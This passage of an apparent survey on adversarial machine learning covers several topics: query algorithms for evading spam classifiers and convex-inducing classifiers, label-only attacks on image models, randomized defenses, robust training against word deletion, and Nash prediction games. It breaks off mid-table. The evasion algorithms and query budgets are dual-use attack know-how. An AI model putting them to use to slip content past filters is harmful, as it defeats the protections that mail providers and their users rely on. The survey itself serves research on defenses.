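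Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, analyzed both kinds of combination. A linear classifier passes the items in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, so the combined filters pass a union or an intersection of half-spaces. Lowd writes in *Research*, a summary on a personal web page, that the results show nonlinear classifiers can also be vulnerable to attacks like those on linear ones. Burago and Lowd (2015), in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, also wrote that efficient attacks existed for certain combinations of linear classifiers. A worst-case proof therefore gives an operator little assurance about the particular filters it runs.

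The same caution applies to ensembles of decision trees, which add up the scores of many small trees of yes-or-no tests. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proved that finding any item with a given label is NP-complete for such a model, even for someone who knows the whole model. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of three-variable logical clauses. Each clause becomes a tree that contributes a large negative score if the assignment violates it, so the total is positive only if the assignment satisfies every clause. But the paper added that the ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy to evade in practice. An ACRE Attacker also avoids this obstacle, because it already has one negative item and only needs another with a lower adversarial cost.

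In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Głuch and Urbanke gave a more general answer to the question of what is provably hard. They derived a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one who knows the model completely. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, which measures how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who has not seen the trained model. They used the bound to prove security guarantees for two classical learning algorithms, each on an artificial task. These guarantees apply only while the attacker has no other sources of information.

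Spammers often have sources of information other than test queries. Lowd and Meek had asked what an Attacker could learn by observation alone when such queries are impractical. Burago and Lowd studied an Attacker with a sample of spam and legitimate mail statistically similar to the filter's training data. The filter judged a message by how well its sequences of characters fitted each kind of mail. The effect of an added word could therefore depend on its position, which makes such a filter more complicated to evade than a linear one. The attack generated new text to append to each message, and disguised the median spam message by making it 11% longer.

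The Attacker's task is much easier if the classifier returns more than a label. Nelson and colleagues observed that if a linear classifier with *D* features returns its score, *D* + 1 queries are enough to recover it completely. The example filter would return its constant, −0.5, for an empty message and 1.5 for a message containing only "pills", so the weight of "pills" is 2.0. Six more queries would reveal the other weights.

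Companies later began selling access to their models through prediction services, many of which return such scores. Someone who steals a model through one of these services wants an accurate copy, whereas Lowd and Meek's Attacker needed to learn only enough to find one item that would get through and was close to the Attacker's ideal.

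## Evading a classifier without learning its boundary (Nelson and colleagues, 2010)

In Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers with continuous features, the Attacker measures every weight before choosing a disguise. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that the Attacker can search directly for a low-cost negative item without measuring the weights. Their method has a lower worst-case limit on the number of queries and also works against many nonlinear classifiers.

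### Classifiers with a convex side

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a solid ball but not a ring. Nelson and colleagues called a classifier convex-inducing if its positive items or its negative items form a convex set. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex, because each lies on one side of a flat boundary. An anomaly detector that draws a sphere around normal behaviour and flags everything outside it has a convex negative set. If a provider runs several linear filters and blocks only what all of them flag, the combined filter has a convex positive set.

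When features can only be present or absent, an ACRE Attacker may need exponentially many queries against a pair of filters combined in this last way. Nelson and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming every feature can take any real value and the Attacker can query any combination of values.

Mapping the boundary of a convex set is hard even under these assumptions. In *Learning convex bodies is hard*, Goyal and Rademacher (2009) constructed a family of convex sets for which the number of random samples a learner needs grows exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions. The bound still holds if the learner can also make membership queries.

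An Attacker doesn't need to learn the whole boundary. After some queries, many classifiers may still be consistent with the answers. The Attacker can stop once it has an item that would be negative and close to the minimum cost under all of them, even if they classify nearly everything else differently. Because this approach does not reverse engineer the classifier, Nelson and colleagues dropped the name ACRE and called the problem near-optimal evasion. The goal is to find a negative item whose cost is at most 1+ε times the MAC.

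### Testing the corners

The Attacker starts with an ideal item *x*ᵃ, which the classifier flags, and measures the cost of changing it with Lowd and Meek's linear cost function, also called a weighted ℓ₁ cost. In this function, *c*_d is the cost of changing feature *d* by one unit. The items with a cost of at most *C* form a cost ball around *x*ᵃ. With two features, the ball is a diamond with four corners. With *D* features, it has 2*D* corners, and each corner is an item of cost *C* that differs from *x*ᵃ in a single feature *d*, raised or lowered by *C*/*c*_d.

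The search depends on the lemma that if the positive set is convex and contains every corner of a cost ball, it contains the whole ball.

To prove it, take any item *x* with a cost of exactly *C*. Let α_d be the share of that cost due to feature *d*, which is *c*_d|*x*_d − *x*ᵃ_d|/*C*. The shares add up to 1. For each feature that *x* changes, let *e*_d be the corner that changes the same feature in the same direction. That corner changes the feature by *C*/*c*_d, and α_d times this amount is exactly the change in *x*. Therefore

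$$x=\sum_d \alpha_d\,e_d$$

so *x* is a weighted average of corners. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so *x* is positive if the corners are. An item with a cost below *C* lies on a straight line between *x*ᵃ and an item with a cost of *C*. Both ends of that line are positive, so the item is too.

Suppose there are two features, each costing 1 per unit to change, and *C* is 10. An item that raises the first feature by 4 and the second by 6 is 0.4 times the corner that raises the first by 10, plus 0.6 times the corner that raises the second by 10.

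The Attacker can find out whether the MAC is above *C* by querying the 2*D* corners. If all of them are positive, every item with a cost of *C* or less is also positive. If one is negative, that corner is a disguise with a cost of *C*. The lemma also implies that the Attacker never has to change more than one feature, as Lowd and Meek had found for linear classifiers. If the Attacker cannot change a feature, it leaves that feature out of the search.

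### Closing in on the minimum cost

The Attacker keeps a lower bound *C*⁺ and an upper bound *C*⁻ on the MAC. The upper bound comes from a negative item it already has. In each round it tests the corners at the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(*C*⁺*C*⁻), because its accuracy target is a ratio. With bounds of 1 and 1,024, it tests a cost of 32. Whatever the answer, the ratio between the bounds falls from 1,024 to 32. Each round replaces the ratio with its square root, so the ratio reaches 1+ε after *L* rounds:

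$$L=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil$$

For those bounds and ε = 0.001, *L* is 13. A classifier with 100 features has 200 corners to test per round, so the search takes at most 2,600 queries.

The search often takes fewer queries because the Attacker ends the round as soon as it finds a negative corner. It also drops every direction in which it has just found a positive corner at the same cost, since convexity guarantees that all lower-cost items in that direction are positive too.

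Nelson and colleagues also showed how to start without a known negative item. The Attacker tests the corners at 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times the lower bound, squaring the multiplier each time, until one is negative. With 100 features, these five rounds take at most 1,000 queries.

### Following one direction for several steps

Nelson and colleagues called this multi-line search. It is slowest when the positive set extends about equally far in every direction, because the Attacker then has to query nearly all the corners in many rounds and can rarely drop a direction. Finishing the search in one direction before starting the next is faster on such a set but slow on one that is much longer in some directions than in others.

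K-step multi-line search combines the two. The Attacker picks one direction and halves the interval *K* times along it alone, again on a logarithmic scale. This gives a candidate lower bound, which it tests in all the other directions. If every answer is positive, the candidate is correct, and the Attacker has made *K* rounds of progress with *K* + 2*D* − 1 queries. This can happen at most ⌈*L*/*K*⌉ times. If an answer is negative, the candidate becomes an upper bound instead, and the Attacker can drop at least one direction. That can happen at most 2*D* − 1 times, because the Attacker would then have only one direction left. Adding up the queries gives a total of at most

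$$L+\left(\left\lceil \frac{L}{K}\right\rceil+K+1\right)\cdot 2D$$

The best choice is to set *K* to √*L*, rounded up. The total then grows like *L* + √*L*·*D*, compared with *L*·*D* for both multi-line search and Lowd and Meek's method of measuring the weights. The improvement is noticeable only if the Attacker wants high accuracy, as these limits for 100 features and bounds of 1 and 1,024 show:

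| ε | *L* | *K* | Multi-line search | K-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 1,400 | 1,407 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 4 | 2,600 | 1,813 |
| 0.000001 | 23 | 5 | 4,600 | 2,223 |

A spammer would hardly care whether a disguise costs 10% or 0.1% more than the minimum, so in practice the simpler search would do.

Nelson and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least *D* or *L* queries in the worst case, whichever is larger. With fewer than *D* queries, some direction remains unexplored, and the positive set could end just beyond the lower bound in that direction. The Attacker needs *L* queries because a classifier could always give the answer that leaves the larger ratio between the bounds, which is at least the square root of the previous ratio. In the example with ε = 0.001, the smallest number of queries that is always enough is therefore between 100 and 1,813.

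The number of queries does not measure how conspicuous the queries are. In every round that raises the lower bound, the classifier flags all the items the Attacker submits, and each differs in only one feature from the item the Attacker wants to send. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the Attacker's intentions easier to guess. They accepted it because they wanted to find out how vulnerable classifiers are to the best possible attack, not to design a practical one.

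### When the negative set is convex

The corner test fails when the negative set is convex but the positive set is not. In the two-feature example, suppose a detector classifies as negative only the items in a small disc around the point where both features are raised by 5. At *C* = 10, all four corners of the diamond are positive, but the middle of one edge is negative.

For this case Nelson and colleagues used a randomized algorithm that Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala had published in 2004. The algorithm tests whether the cost ball for a given cost *C* overlaps the negative set. It starts at the known negative item and takes a random walk through the negative set. At each step it picks a random direction, makes queries to find how far the negative set extends that way, and moves to a random point within that range. After about *D*³ steps, the walk reaches an almost uniformly random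 negative item.

The algorithm collects about *D* of these samples. If one has a cost of *C* or less, the Attacker has a new upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm averages samples to estimate the center of the set, makes a flat cut through that point that leaves the whole cost ball on one side, and discards the other side. It then repeats this on what remains. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. If no sample has landed inside the ball after about *D* cuts, the set and the ball are very unlikely to overlap, and *C* becomes a lower bound.

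Multiplying the steps, samples and cuts gives about *D*⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features that is on the order of 10 billion queries, so the method is efficient only in theory. An Attacker who does not know which set is convex can run both searches.

A better algorithm might need far fewer queries, but probably not as few as for a convex positive set. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) constructs two slanted boxes in *n* dimensions that are identical except that one is three times as long in a hidden direction. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of *n*²/log² *n* membership queries, which limits how quickly any algorithm can optimize a linear objective over a convex set. The ℓ₁ cost is linear as long as each feature stays on one side of its ideal value, so an Attacker seeking high accuracy would probably face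 a similar limit.

### Straight-line distance

A different cost function can reverse which case is easier. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also considered the ℓ₂ cost, which is the straight-line distance from the ideal item. If the positive set is convex, every algorithm then needs at least this many queries in the worst case:

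$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

For ε = 0.1, this is about 1,100 queries with 10 features and about 2 × 10³⁷ with 100.

This is because an ℓ₂ ball is round, so it has no small set of corners to test. Suppose the classifier flags everything the Attacker tries within a distance *R* of the ideal item. If the Attacker has not tried any direction close to some point on the ball's surface, the positive set could have a flat slice missing there, and that slice could contain negative items less than *R*/(1+ε) from the ideal item. To rule this out for ε = 0.1, the Attacker must query enough directions that every possible direction is within about 25 degrees of one of them. The number required grows exponentially with the number of features.

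Under ℓ₂ cost, the corner search can still find an item whose cost is within a factor of about √*D* of the minimum, or 10 with 100 features. The random-walk method also still works for a convex negative set, because it requires only that the cost function be convex. The table shows how the number of queries grows, ignoring logarithmic factors in the second row.

| | ℓ₁ cost | ℓ₂ cost |
|---|---|---|
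| Convex positive set | *L* + √*L*·*D* | exponential in *D* |
| Convex negative set | *D*⁵ | *D*⁵ |

The 2012 journal version kept the main conclusion that under ℓ₁ cost an Attacker can efficiently reach any level of accuracy, whichever set is convex. Nelson and colleagues considered ℓ₁ a natural choice for spam because it adds up the edits to a message. A security guarantee based on the ℓ₂ result would not reassure a mail provider much, because a spammer who counts edits may still evade the same filter easily.

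### The open problems of 2010

In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues listed ten open questions. Half concerned the existing theory. The upper and lower bounds did not match, and nobody knew whether a deterministic algorithm could efficiently evade every convex-inducing classifier. Learning the whole boundary was no harder than evasion for linear classifiers but strictly harder for convex-inducing classifiers in general. Nelson and colleagues asked whether the two tasks were equally hard for any class in between.

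They also asked which non-convex classifiers an Attacker can evade efficiently. If the positive set is in one piece but has many dents, a search can settle in one dent and miss a deeper one elsewhere. If the negative set is in several pieces, one may be a tiny pocket right beside the ideal item, and the Attacker has little hope of finding that pocket without knowing more about the classifier. The Attacker may be able to get this knowledge for a support vector machine, whose boundary can be curved but depends on only a subset of its training examples. If the subset is small, an Attacker that finds those examples can reconstruct the classifier.

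The other questions concerned changes to the model. Four covered classifiers that return more than a label, randomized classifiers, queries that have to be real e-mails, and filters that retrain during the attack. In the fifth, the Attacker has data similar to the Learner's training data. The Attacker could train its own classifier, compute its MAC without any queries, and use the result as a first lower bound. This would help because lower bounds usually take more queries to establish than upper bounds.

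Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound, which they derived from the unpredictability of the boundary, concerns an attacker in a similar position but doesn't require the classifier to have a convex side. Their attacker knows the training method and the distribution of the data, but not the training examples. It has unlimited computing power and must cause at least half the errors that it could cause with full knowledge of the classifier. After *q* yes-or-no answers, it can choose among at most 2^*q* plans of attack. If no single plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to succeed reliably.

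In one of their artificial tasks, the classifier gives each item the label of the most similar training example, and the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each example affects only the nearby part of the boundary, so learning about one part reveals little about the rest. In a linear classifier, each weight affects the whole boundary, so learning about one part reveals more about the others.

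Easy evasion can help the Learner. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that if an attacker can always find a successful attack when one exists, using only a few queries chosen in advance, then a Learner needs relatively few examples to train a robust classifier of the same type.

### Randomizing the classifier

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked which classifiers are easy to evade and whether randomization helps. They first argued that a fixed classifier is easy to copy. If the Learner can train a type of classifier efficiently, the Attacker can use the same method on items the finished classifier has labeled. The Learner's own classifier fits these labels perfectly, so with enough data the Attacker can make the copy as accurate as they like.

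Vorobeychik and Li considered this a practical answer to the question of which classifiers are easy to evade. But the copy is accurate only on average, over items from the ordinary distribution, so it may still be wrong about the rare items an Attacker is looking for, as with the filter that blocks all but two messages.

They then considered a Learner that has two classifiers and picks one at random for each item. Let *p* be the probability of using the first, and let Δ be the fraction of items on which the two disagree. Even with unlimited data, the Attacker's best copy is wrong on a fraction Δ·min(*p*, 1−*p*) of items. This fraction is largest when *p* is one half.

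Now suppose the Attacker tailors an item to get past one of the two classifiers. The item always succeeds against that classifier and succeeds with probability 1−Δ against the other. The Attacker will prepare for whichever classifier the Learner uses more often, so the Learner should use both equally, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1−Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of items, the attack succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 100% against a fixed classifier.

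The benefit is smaller still for good classifiers, because two accurate classifiers rarely disagree. If each is wrong on 2% of items, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li pointed out that better accuracy on ordinary data weakens this defense.

They found that the Learner should usually not randomize against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of items instead of one carefully chosen item. Such an attack works about equally well whichever classifier the Learner uses, so the Learner might as well use the more accurate one. They thought spam was closer to an indiscriminate attack, while spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular victim, was closer to a targeted one.

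Vorobeychik and Li also ran experiments on e-mail from the energy company Enron. They divided the features into two groups, trained a classifier on each and chose between the two at random. This made the Attacker's copy less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the Learner's training set grew and the two classifiers became more alike. They analyze the best defense for only two classifiers, and they measure how often the Attacker succeeds rather than how many membership queries the Attacker needs. Their analysis therefore does not establish whether randomization can make near-optimal evasion provably slower.

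### Label-only attacks on modern models

The bounds for convex-inducing classifiers give no guarantee against modern image classifiers, whose boundaries need not have a convex side, so researchers mostly compare attacks by experiment. The attacker's situation is still much the same. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label, starts with at least one image that already has the label it wants, and has limits on how many queries it can make and how much it can change the original image. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) attributes the difficulty to labels changing only near the boundary, which confines the search to a narrow region. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found that substitute models can help guide the search, much as Nelson and colleagues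 had hoped for an attacker with its own data. The total number of queries may be the wrong thing to minimize. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that flagged queries are worse for the attacker because they can get its account slowed down or suspended. Their attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed far more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that classifiers flag about half the queries in earlier label-only attacks, whereas attacks designed for stealth can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones.

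## Worst-case learning and simultaneous-move games (2006–2012)

In work on near-optimal evasion, the Attacker tries to get past a classifier that is already trained. A Learner can also prepare for attacks during training, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model, but there the Learner had to know the Attacker's costs and beliefs. Between 2006 and 2012, researchers developed two alternatives. One assumes that the Attacker will do the Learner as much harm as possible within some limit, so the Learner only has to know the limit. The other gives the Attacker its own interests and has both sides choose at the same time.

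### An Attacker who deletes words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered an Attacker who can delete up to *K* features from each item and can choose different ones every time. Deleting a feature sets it to zero, as when a word is removed from a message. They also had in mind dead camera pixels and failed sensors, which have the same effect. They used a minimax strategy, looking for the classifier that performs best under the worst possible deletions, without trying to estimate how likely each deletion was.

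In the example filter, "pills cheap" scores 3.0. If *K* is 1, the most harmful deletion is "pills", which lowers the score to 1.0, and the filter still flags the message. If *K* is 2, the Attacker also deletes "cheap", the score falls to the constant of −0.5, and the message gets through. The empty message can't sell anything, but this model doesn't penalize the Attacker for lost sales. *K* replaces Dalvi and colleagues' cost function, and the Attacker can make up to *K* deletions without penalty.

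For a linear classifier, the damage is easy to calculate. Let *y* be +1 for a positive item and −1 for a negative one. Feature *j* contributes *y w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ to the evidence for the correct class, and deleting the feature removes that contribution. The worst deletions are the *K* features with the largest contributions, and the total damage *s* is the sum of those contributions. With 57 features and a *K* of 10, there are about 43 billion possible sets of deletions, but the Attacker can find the worst set by sorting 57 numbers.

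Globerson and Roweis built this damage into the support vector machine, which in its linear form chooses the weights *w* that minimize

$$\frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\big[1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\big]_+$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and *C* sets the balance between the two terms. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. An item therefore adds nothing to the sum if its score is on the correct side by at least 1, and otherwise it adds the shortfall. This quantity is the hinge loss. The robust version adds the damage *s*ᵢ inside the brackets:

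$$\big[1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_i\big]_+$$

For "pills cheap", the damage is 2.0 if *K* is 1, and the loss is still zero. If *K* is 2, the damage is 3.5 and the loss is 1.5.

The Learner can lower this loss by spreading its weight over more words. Suppose one kind of spam always contains the same four words. One filter gives the first word a weight of 3.5 and ignores the rest, while another gives each word 0.875. With the constant of −0.5, both score the spam at 3.0. When the Attacker deletes one word, the first filter's score can fall to −0.5, but the second's falls only to about 2.1. Ordinary training already favors even weights a little, because it penalizes the sum of their squares. Globerson and Roweis considered that too generic, since it ignores which features' deletion would harm the classifier most.

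### Turning two opposing problems into one

Sorting the contributions works only when the weights are known, but during training the Learner is still choosing them. Each new set of weights can change which deletions are worst, so the Learner has to minimize a quantity that the Attacker is maximizing.

Globerson and Roweis removed the conflict with linear programming duality. Under mild conditions, a problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints has a counterpart that is a minimization problem with the same answer. If *u*ⱼ is the contribution of feature *j*, the sum of the *K* largest contributions equals

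$$s=\min_z\Big\{Kz+\sum_j\,[u_j-z]_+\Big\}$$

The formula adds the cutoff *z* once for each of the *K* deletions, then adds the part of each contribution that exceeds *z*. In "pills cheap", the contributions are 2.0 and 1.5. For *K* = 1, a cutoff of 3.0 gives 3.0, and a cutoff of 1.0 gives 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Any cutoff from 1.5 to 2.0 gives the lowest result, 2.0, which equals the contribution of "pills".

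The Learner can now choose the weights and the cutoffs together, because both choices lower the same quantity. The result is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently and in which any local minimum is also the overall minimum. Its main drawback is its size, with roughly one variable for every feature of every training item, whereas an ordinary support vector machine has one per feature and one per item. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for around a thousand items with around a thousand features.

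They also considered a weaker Attacker, who must delete the same *K* features from every item. This version is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve it. The Attacker can no longer sort each item's contributions separately, because a deletion that badly damages one message may not affect another.

### What the deletion experiments tested

Globerson and Roweis first generated artificial items with 20 features, one of which had by far the largest effect on the class. They trained an ordinary support vector machine and the robust version with *K* = 1 and then deleted the strong feature from a growing share of the test items. The ordinary classifier's error rose with that share, while the robust classifier's stayed roughly constant.

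They then used pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9. They trained on 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. The robust classifier again lost less accuracy. The deletions it was trained to withstand were targeted. For example, deleting the 50 most damaging pixels from one handwritten 5 made it look very much like a 3.

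For spam, they used a public collection of 4,601 messages with 57 features each, and 5,000 messages with 185 features each from one author's mailbox. They trained on only 50 messages, chose *K* and the other settings on another 200, and tested on 300. On the public collection, the robust filter did better than the other filter even when they deleted nothing. On the private mail, it did better until they deleted about 20 words per message. Beyond that, both filters did no better than calling every message legitimate.

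The digit and spam tests deleted features at random instead of using the Attacker that the method was designed to withstand. They show that preparing for the worst case also helps with milder damage, most of all when the Learner sets *K* below the actual number of deletions. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from images of 4 and 7, the best *K* was 25.

Globerson, Roweis and two colleagues ran a larger test for a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They trained on 4,000 messages from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others. With 206,908 words, the quadratic program would have had more than 800 million variables, so they used a method that repeatedly finds the worst deletions for the current weights and improves the weights in response. An ordinary support vector machine classified 77.2% of the test messages correctly, and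 the robust one, with *K* = 14, 86.6%. They had not altered the test messages, so the improvement shows that the robust filter coped better with other people's mail, but not how it would do against spammers who react to it.

The chapter acknowledged that a real spammer may not know the filter's details, which would make the spammer weaker than the model's Attacker. Preparing for too strong an Attacker can lower accuracy, so the chapter recommended choosing *K* on held-out mail, even if the best value is zero. It also noted that spammers add good words and change spellings, which deletion does not cover. The method may still give some indirect protection against added good words, because the Attacker also deletes words from legitimate mail during training. This discourages the filter from relying on a single word such as "linguistics".

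### Other worst cases

*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach from deletions to any set of changes for which a program can find the worst one. For spam, the Attacker could multiply the counts of up to *K* words by a factor between a lower and an upper limit. Limits of 0 and 1 give deletion as a special case. On the same three inboxes, but with the messages prepared differently, an ordinary support vector machine averaged 74.8% accuracy, the deletion method 81.7% and the scaling method 83.7%. In the best scaling model, the Attacker could change ten words, by factors from 0.5 to 8. Multiplication can make a word more frequent but cannot add one that is absent, so this Attacker could not carry out most good-word attacks.

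Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, gave each feature a value and limited the total value, rather than the number, of the features that the Attacker could remove. They also limited the size of the largest weight, which pushes the classifier to use many features. In one test, they created items with 20 ordinary features and labels that were wrong 20% of the time, and added two features that copied the label. A support vector machine relied almost entirely on the copies, and its error rose from zero to 47.7% when Dekel and Shamir removed both. Their own classifier, for which they had assigned the copies especially high values, had an error of 22%, close to the unavoidable 20%. They also proved limits on the error on new items under attack, and developed a faster method that handles one example at a time but seemed less accurate.

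One of Teo and colleagues' algorithms finds the worst change to an item, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed item, and goes on to the next. In the 2010s researchers began to train neural networks in much the same way, under the name adversarial training. The weights *w* minimize the average loss after the worst change δ in some permitted set Δ:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(w;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

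Sorting gives the exact worst deletions for a linear filter. Training a neural network against worst-case changes usually relies on a short search for a damaging change to the input, and a better search may later find a worse one. In 2025 and 2026 adversarial training was still a standard defense for image classifiers, although it takes much more computation than ordinary training and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

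### An Attacker with costs of its own

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave the Attacker a separate goal. "Static" means that both sides choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) corrected the theory and tested it on much more email.

The Learner chooses the weights *w*. The other player stands for everyone who sends mail, legitimate senders included, and changes each training message *x*ᵢ into *x*ᵢ′. These changed messages represent what the senders will do in the future. Each side tries to minimize its own cost:

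$$\theta_L=\sum_i c_{L,i}\,\ell_L(w\cdot x_i',\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\theta_A=\sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w\cdot x_i',\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2$$

The numbers *c* set how much each message matters to each side. The second term in the Learner's cost penalizes large weights, and the second term in the senders' cost penalizes changes to their messages. The multipliers ρ_L and ρ_A set the strength of these penalties.

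In one version, Nash logistic regression, the sender's loss for a message with score *t* is log(1 + *e*ᵗ), whether or not the message is spam, because no sender wants a high score. The Learner's loss is log(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) for spam and log(1 + *e*ᵗ) for legitimate mail. The two sides therefore have opposite interests for spam but the same interest for legitimate mail, which a zero-sum model cannot represent.

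The Attacker must weigh its gains from changing a message against the penalty for the change. If a spammer can only delete whole words from "pills cheap", each deletion adds half of ρ_A to its total cost. The table shows the spammer's total cost for three values of ρ_A when all messages are equally important.

| Words deleted | Score | ρ_A = 4 | ρ_A = 2 | ρ_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
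| pills | 1.0 | 3.31 | 2.31 | 1.81 |
| pills, cheap | −0.5 | 4.47 | 2.47 | 1.47 |

At ρ_A = 4 the spammer leaves the message unchanged, at 2 it deletes "pills", and at 1 it deletes both words. The worst-case Attacker with *K* = 2 would always delete both. However, the logistic loss is only a rough proxy for income. At ρ_A = 2, deleting "pills" reduces the spammer's cost even though the filter still blocks the message.

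### When the game has exactly one equilibrium

The game may have no Nash equilibrium or several. If there are several, each side may play its part of a different equilibrium, like two drivers who meet when one keeps left and the other keeps right. Brückner and colleagues pointed out that the resulting costs can be arbitrarily high for both sides.

They proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the game meets three conditions:

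- Each side chooses from a closed and bounded set, so a best response always exists and the weights cannot grow forever.
- Each set is convex, so a side can also choose any mixture of two permitted choices. This excludes features that are only ever 0 or 1.
- The losses are convex and the penalties strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each side then has a single best response, which shifts gradually as the other side's choice changes.

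Under these conditions, unlike in matching pennies, the players have a pair of pure strategies that are best responses to each other. Real filters, however, often record only whether a word is present or absent. Brückner and colleagues argued that allowing fractions of a word gives the Attacker too much freedom, which makes the filter more defensive than necessary, but still less defensive than a worst-case filter.

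Uniqueness requires more. For any pair of choices *a*, put the slopes of both sides' costs, each with respect to that side's own choices, into one long list *g*(*a*). At an equilibrium, no permitted move lowers the cost of the side that makes it. If *a* and *b* are both equilibria, this means that

$$g(a)\cdot(b-a)\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad g(b)\cdot(a-b)\ge0$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))·(*a* − *b*) ≤ 0. There cannot be two equilibria if this product is always positive for different *a* and *b*. To guarantee that, Brückner and colleagues studied the matrix *M* of derivatives of *g*, which describes how each side's slopes respond to both sides' moves. They looked for conditions that make *M* positive definite, meaning that *z·Mz* is positive for every nonzero vector *z*. This is also why they required losses and penalties with continuous second derivatives.

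The most restrictive condition, which the logistic losses satisfy, is that both losses have the same curvature at every score. Part of the matrix then reduces to a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Brückner and colleagues called the condition a crucial restriction because the equilibrium may not be unique if the two cost functions differ arbitrarily.

The penalties must also be strong enough. If all messages matter equally, it is sufficient in Nash logistic regression that

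$$\rho_L\,\rho_A\ge1$$

The penalties discourage each side from moving. If they are too weak, a small move by one side can provoke a larger one by the other, and the game may have more than one equilibrium. The condition also means that if the Attacker is penalized only lightly for changing messages, the Learner must keep its weights small, which it should do anyway if its training data is a poor guide to future mail.

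The last condition is that either both sides give each message the same importance, or the cost of changing one message does not depend on how the Attacker changes the others. The squared distance in θ_A meets the second alternative.

The 2009 paper had also stated a uniqueness theorem, but according to Brückner and colleagues' 2011 preprint of the journal paper, the mathematician Christian Kanzow found a flaw in its proof in 2010. The proof split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the whole matrix behaved well. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors, and they do not add up in this way:

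$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the left have only the eigenvalue 1, but the eigenvalues of their sum are 12 and −8. Kanzow joined the other two to write the corrected version.

### Finding the equilibrium

For any pair of choices, each side may be able to reduce its loss by switching to its best response while the other stays put. The sum of the two possible reductions is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so a program can find the equilibrium by minimizing that sum. Brückner and colleagues' first algorithm calculates both best responses and moves each side part of the way toward its own. It keeps dividing the step size by five until the sum falls by enough, then repeats the process from the new position.

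Partial steps dampen swings like those in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, where each side moved all the way to its best response. The algorithm converges under the uniqueness conditions.

The second algorithm avoids repeatedly searching for best responses. It takes a trial step that lowers each side's loss, then uses the slopes at the trial point to take the real step from the original position. Each round is much faster, but the algorithm often needs several thousand. The experiments did not show which algorithm is faster overall. The first took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

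With random starting points, both algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when the condition on the penalties held, and also when the product of the penalties was up to four times too small. When the product was 8 or 16 times too small, some runs did not converge or began to approach different equilibria.

### The spam case study

Brückner and colleagues used four collections totalling about 480,000 messages: mail from an e-mail provider, public mailing lists, their own mail and a public research collection. For each model, they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 2,000 oldest in a collection. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

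Real spammers may not play an equilibrium, so the first test was partly artificial. The senders either left their messages alone or changed them as the equilibrium prescribes. The table compares ordinary logistic regression, listed first, with the Nash version.

| Collection | Messages unchanged | Equilibrium changes |
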